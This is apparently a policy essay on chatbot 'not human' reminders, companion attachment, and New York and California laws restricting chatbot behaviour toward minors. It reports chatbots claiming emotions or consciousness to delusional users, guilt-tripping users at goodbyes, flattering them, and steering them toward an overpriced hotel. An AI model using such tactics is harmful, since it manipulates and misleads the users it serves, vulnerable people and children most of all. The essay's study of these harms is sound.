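Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base the second step partly on their own earlier study of Replika. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that the company clearly advertises Replika as an AI, yet people formed long friendships and romances with it. This shows that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't always prevent attachment, but not that the knowledge has no effect. Even if it halved the number of people who became attached, researchers who interviewed only those who did would still find that all of them knew.

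The claim that reminders deepen attachment is also hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know the chatbot isn't human. If people confide because they know this, they should confide just as much without a reminder. A reminder might still have an effect by bringing this back to mind when a user has stopped thinking about it. But it could then weaken the user's attachment just as easily as encourage them to confide, and the argument doesn't show which effect would be larger.

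The prediction about loneliness is more plausible, because a reminder would only have to draw attention to something that already makes some users sad. They get real support from a chatbot but are unhappy that it comes from a machine, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder would hurt more in a conversation about being lonely than in a lighter one.

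Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have the weakest evidence for their most serious concern, that a vulnerable person who hears that a companion doesn't exist in this reality might think about leaving this reality to join it. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, and press coverage of two teenagers who had shown an interest in moving to alternate realities before their deaths. Campos-Castillo accepts that outside stress and mental health problems could explain both the teenagers' interest in alternate realities and their use of chatbots. Laestadius also recalls Replika users who described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved erratically, but a companion that suddenly acts out of character is very different from a routine notice on the screen.

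Neither researcher wants companies to conceal what a chatbot is. Laestadius would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are and companies from being vague about it in their marketing. She objects to reminders that interrupt people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

### The case for reminding people anyway

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, agrees that users know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argues that people still start to treat an AI as if it were human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached. Kokal points out that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such reminders.

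The two sides therefore disagree more about how a reminder affects users than about what users already know. Bores's version of the argument can hold even if the reminder tells users nothing new, but it requires the reminder to appear during the conversation. New York's rule guarantees that only for people who talk for three hours.

A notice could still inform people who are confused. The European exception could leave some of them out, because what is obvious to a careful adult may not be obvious to a young child or to someone with dementia. By contrast, New York's latest law on chatbots and children, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), treats a chatbot's output as deceptive if it could mislead even "credulous and unthinking minors".

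New York's notice doesn't address the false belief of other users, such as the 19 people with delusions who treated their chatbots as sentient. Higley's interview describes the notice as also saying that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the law as enacted doesn't require those words. The chatbot could still contradict a notice that included them. In those 19 people's chats, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied feelings or consciousness. At that rate, a user who received one message a minute would read about 38 such messages in the three hours between notices (180 × 0.212). The researchers chose these users because they had come to harm, so most people's chats probably contain far fewer.

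The other common defence is that a notice has almost no downside, so it's worth having even if it helps only a few people. This is true of a line of text on an opening screen, but less clearly so of a message that appears while someone is describing a bereavement, if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about isolated users. People may also learn to ignore a notice they see every day, and then miss a more important one.

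### How could researchers test a reminder?

Some experiments come close to testing reminders, but they measured persuasion. In the British experiment on political outreach, people's opinions moved just as far when a banner identified the chatbot as an AI throughout the conversation as when there was no banner. Almost everyone already knew it was an AI, so the result fits the view that reminders add little. It doesn't show whether a banner would affect how attached people become over several months.

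The experiments on closeness are also only indirect evidence of whether reminders work. German students who thought their partner was an AI felt somewhat less close to it than students who thought it was human. A reminder makes a much smaller change, because it repeats what the user already believes.

Researchers could test Bores's argument against that of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo by randomly assigning regular users of a companion app to four groups: no reminder, a reminder that the companion is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, or both messages. California's notice for minors combines the two messages, so if it worked, nobody could tell whether users had benefited from remembering that the companion was artificial or from pausing.

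Rare harms would be much harder to detect. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three", if nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. A trial in which 3,000 people saw reminders and none had a crisis would rule out only rates above one in a thousand. An app with a million users could still have up to a thousand people in crisis because of its reminders. Such crises also happen without reminders, so a real trial would need far more people to detect an increase.

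Laestadius adds that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval to experiment on people already in emotional crisis, the group it matters most to study. She told Kokal that chatbot companies hold the relevant data, and that ideally they would share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

### Teaching people to be on guard

Warnings work better when they give users something to look for. Orchinik and Rand's general warning about manipulation, the labels that exposed a chatbot's tactics, and the cartoon watchdog's alerts all made people much harder to steer.

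In all three cases, people saw the warning just before or during the conversation. Remembering a lesson from school when a chatbot recommends a loan six months later is much harder. The results therefore show what well-timed warnings can do, but not how long the protection lasts. A company that has told its chatbot to push an overpriced hotel also has no reason to warn users, so the warnings would have to come from the browser, the phone or another independent program.

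Practice may work better than explanation alone, since Sagarin's lessons on advertising worked best once people had seen that they could be fooled. A chatbot lesson could copy this by letting students take advice from a biased assistant and then showing them its instructions. This might reduce students' overconfidence in their own skills, which ordinary AI literacy courses could increase.

These methods are much harder to apply to attachment. A student can learn to ask whether a hotel recommendation is biased, and that question has a right answer. But someone who enjoys a companion chatbot's sympathy and knows it is artificial isn't making a factual mistake that a lesson could correct. Lessons might instead teach people to notice changes in their own lives, such as cancelling plans with friends to talk to a chatbot.

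Limits on use don't require users to notice anything. Under SB 1119, the default limits for children in California will be one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a child could spend two hours on one company's app and then open another's. It is also long compared with the sessions in experiments. Kirk and colleagues found differences in attachment among adults who talked to an AI for only five to ten minutes a day. Limits may help children who would otherwise chat all night, but they would do little to prevent a bond from forming in short daily conversations.

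It is also unclear how much a limit would help heavy users, because their long hours may be a result of loneliness rather than its cause. If so, a limit would treat only a symptom and might take away a source of comfort. Researchers would have to assign limits at random to find out.

### Changing the chatbot instead of the user

The newest laws regulate more of the chatbot's own behavior. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S. 9051-B in October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it bans twelve chatbot features for users under 18. Some, such as promoting suicide or producing sexual material, have little to do with critical distance. Others are ordinary ways of seeming friendly, and experiments have tested several of these.

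| What New York bars with minors | Closest evidence, all from adults |
|---|---|
| Claiming human emotions or a personal relationship, or asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings | People felt more connected to a warm AI than to a cold one |
| Emotional appeals | Sounding hurt at a goodbye kept people chatting longer |
| Flattery | People whose AI took their side felt surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
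| Using personal details from an earlier session | Giving an AI a memory had little effect on attachment |

The evidence for changing how chatbots behave is stronger than any evidence for reminders, because researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour and people's reactions changed with it. But it doesn't show which behaviours matter. The warm AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made jokes, talked about "itself" and probably agreed with people more, all at once. If people mainly responded to the jokes, a law banning claims of emotion might leave most of the effect intact.

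Better chatbot behaviour also protects users who aren't paying attention. Many participants in the watchdog experiment flagged nothing, but they would have needed no vigilance if the chatbot had described the hotels fairly. Similarly, a user who says goodnight to a companion chatbot has no pressure to resist if it simply says goodnight back. The wellbeing app Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 simulated goodbyes, which by the rule of three suggests a true rate below about 1.5%. However, people may use it for different reasons than they use a romantic app.

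California's SB 1119 is more flexible than New York's law. It requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. It bars only praise that is excessive for the context, so a chatbot could still congratulate a child on solving a difficult equation. New York bans flattery without defining it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

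Under New York's law, a chatbot may not use what a child told it about their health or wellbeing more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. If a teenager mentions self-harm one evening and asks about painkillers the next, the chatbot couldn't connect the two. California's law also switches off long-term memory by default, but its definition of long-term memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so a chatbot could still use that information.

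Both laws also risk the kind of harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect from reminders. Replika users grieved in 2023 when an update made their companions colder overnight. A 15-year-old in New York who is attached to an affectionate companion may find in January that it no longer remembers yesterday's conversation or says that it cares. Some adults may have the same experience, because every user gets the child's version, without the banned features, until the operator has checked their age (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Companies could soften the change by announcing it in advance and letting users save their old chats.

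*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119. The law may produce evidence about whether such changes work. Independent auditors will have to describe a company's safeguards and document how it tested their effectiveness, with the first audits due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Full reports that reach the attorney general will stay confidential, though companies must publish a summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million don't need an audit before 2032, which probably exempts many makers of companion apps until then. From 2028, companies must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but a child who uses them easily could still be just as attached to the chatbot.

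These restrictions are meant for children, and extending them to adults would be harder to justify. Adults who choose an affectionate companion, knowing that it is software, can reasonably object to a law that makes it less affectionate for their own good. Their knowledge may not prevent attachment, but it makes the choice more clearly their own. The objection is weaker for tactics that users didn't ask for, such as pressure to stay after a goodbye, because a company could remove those without taking away the companion they chose.
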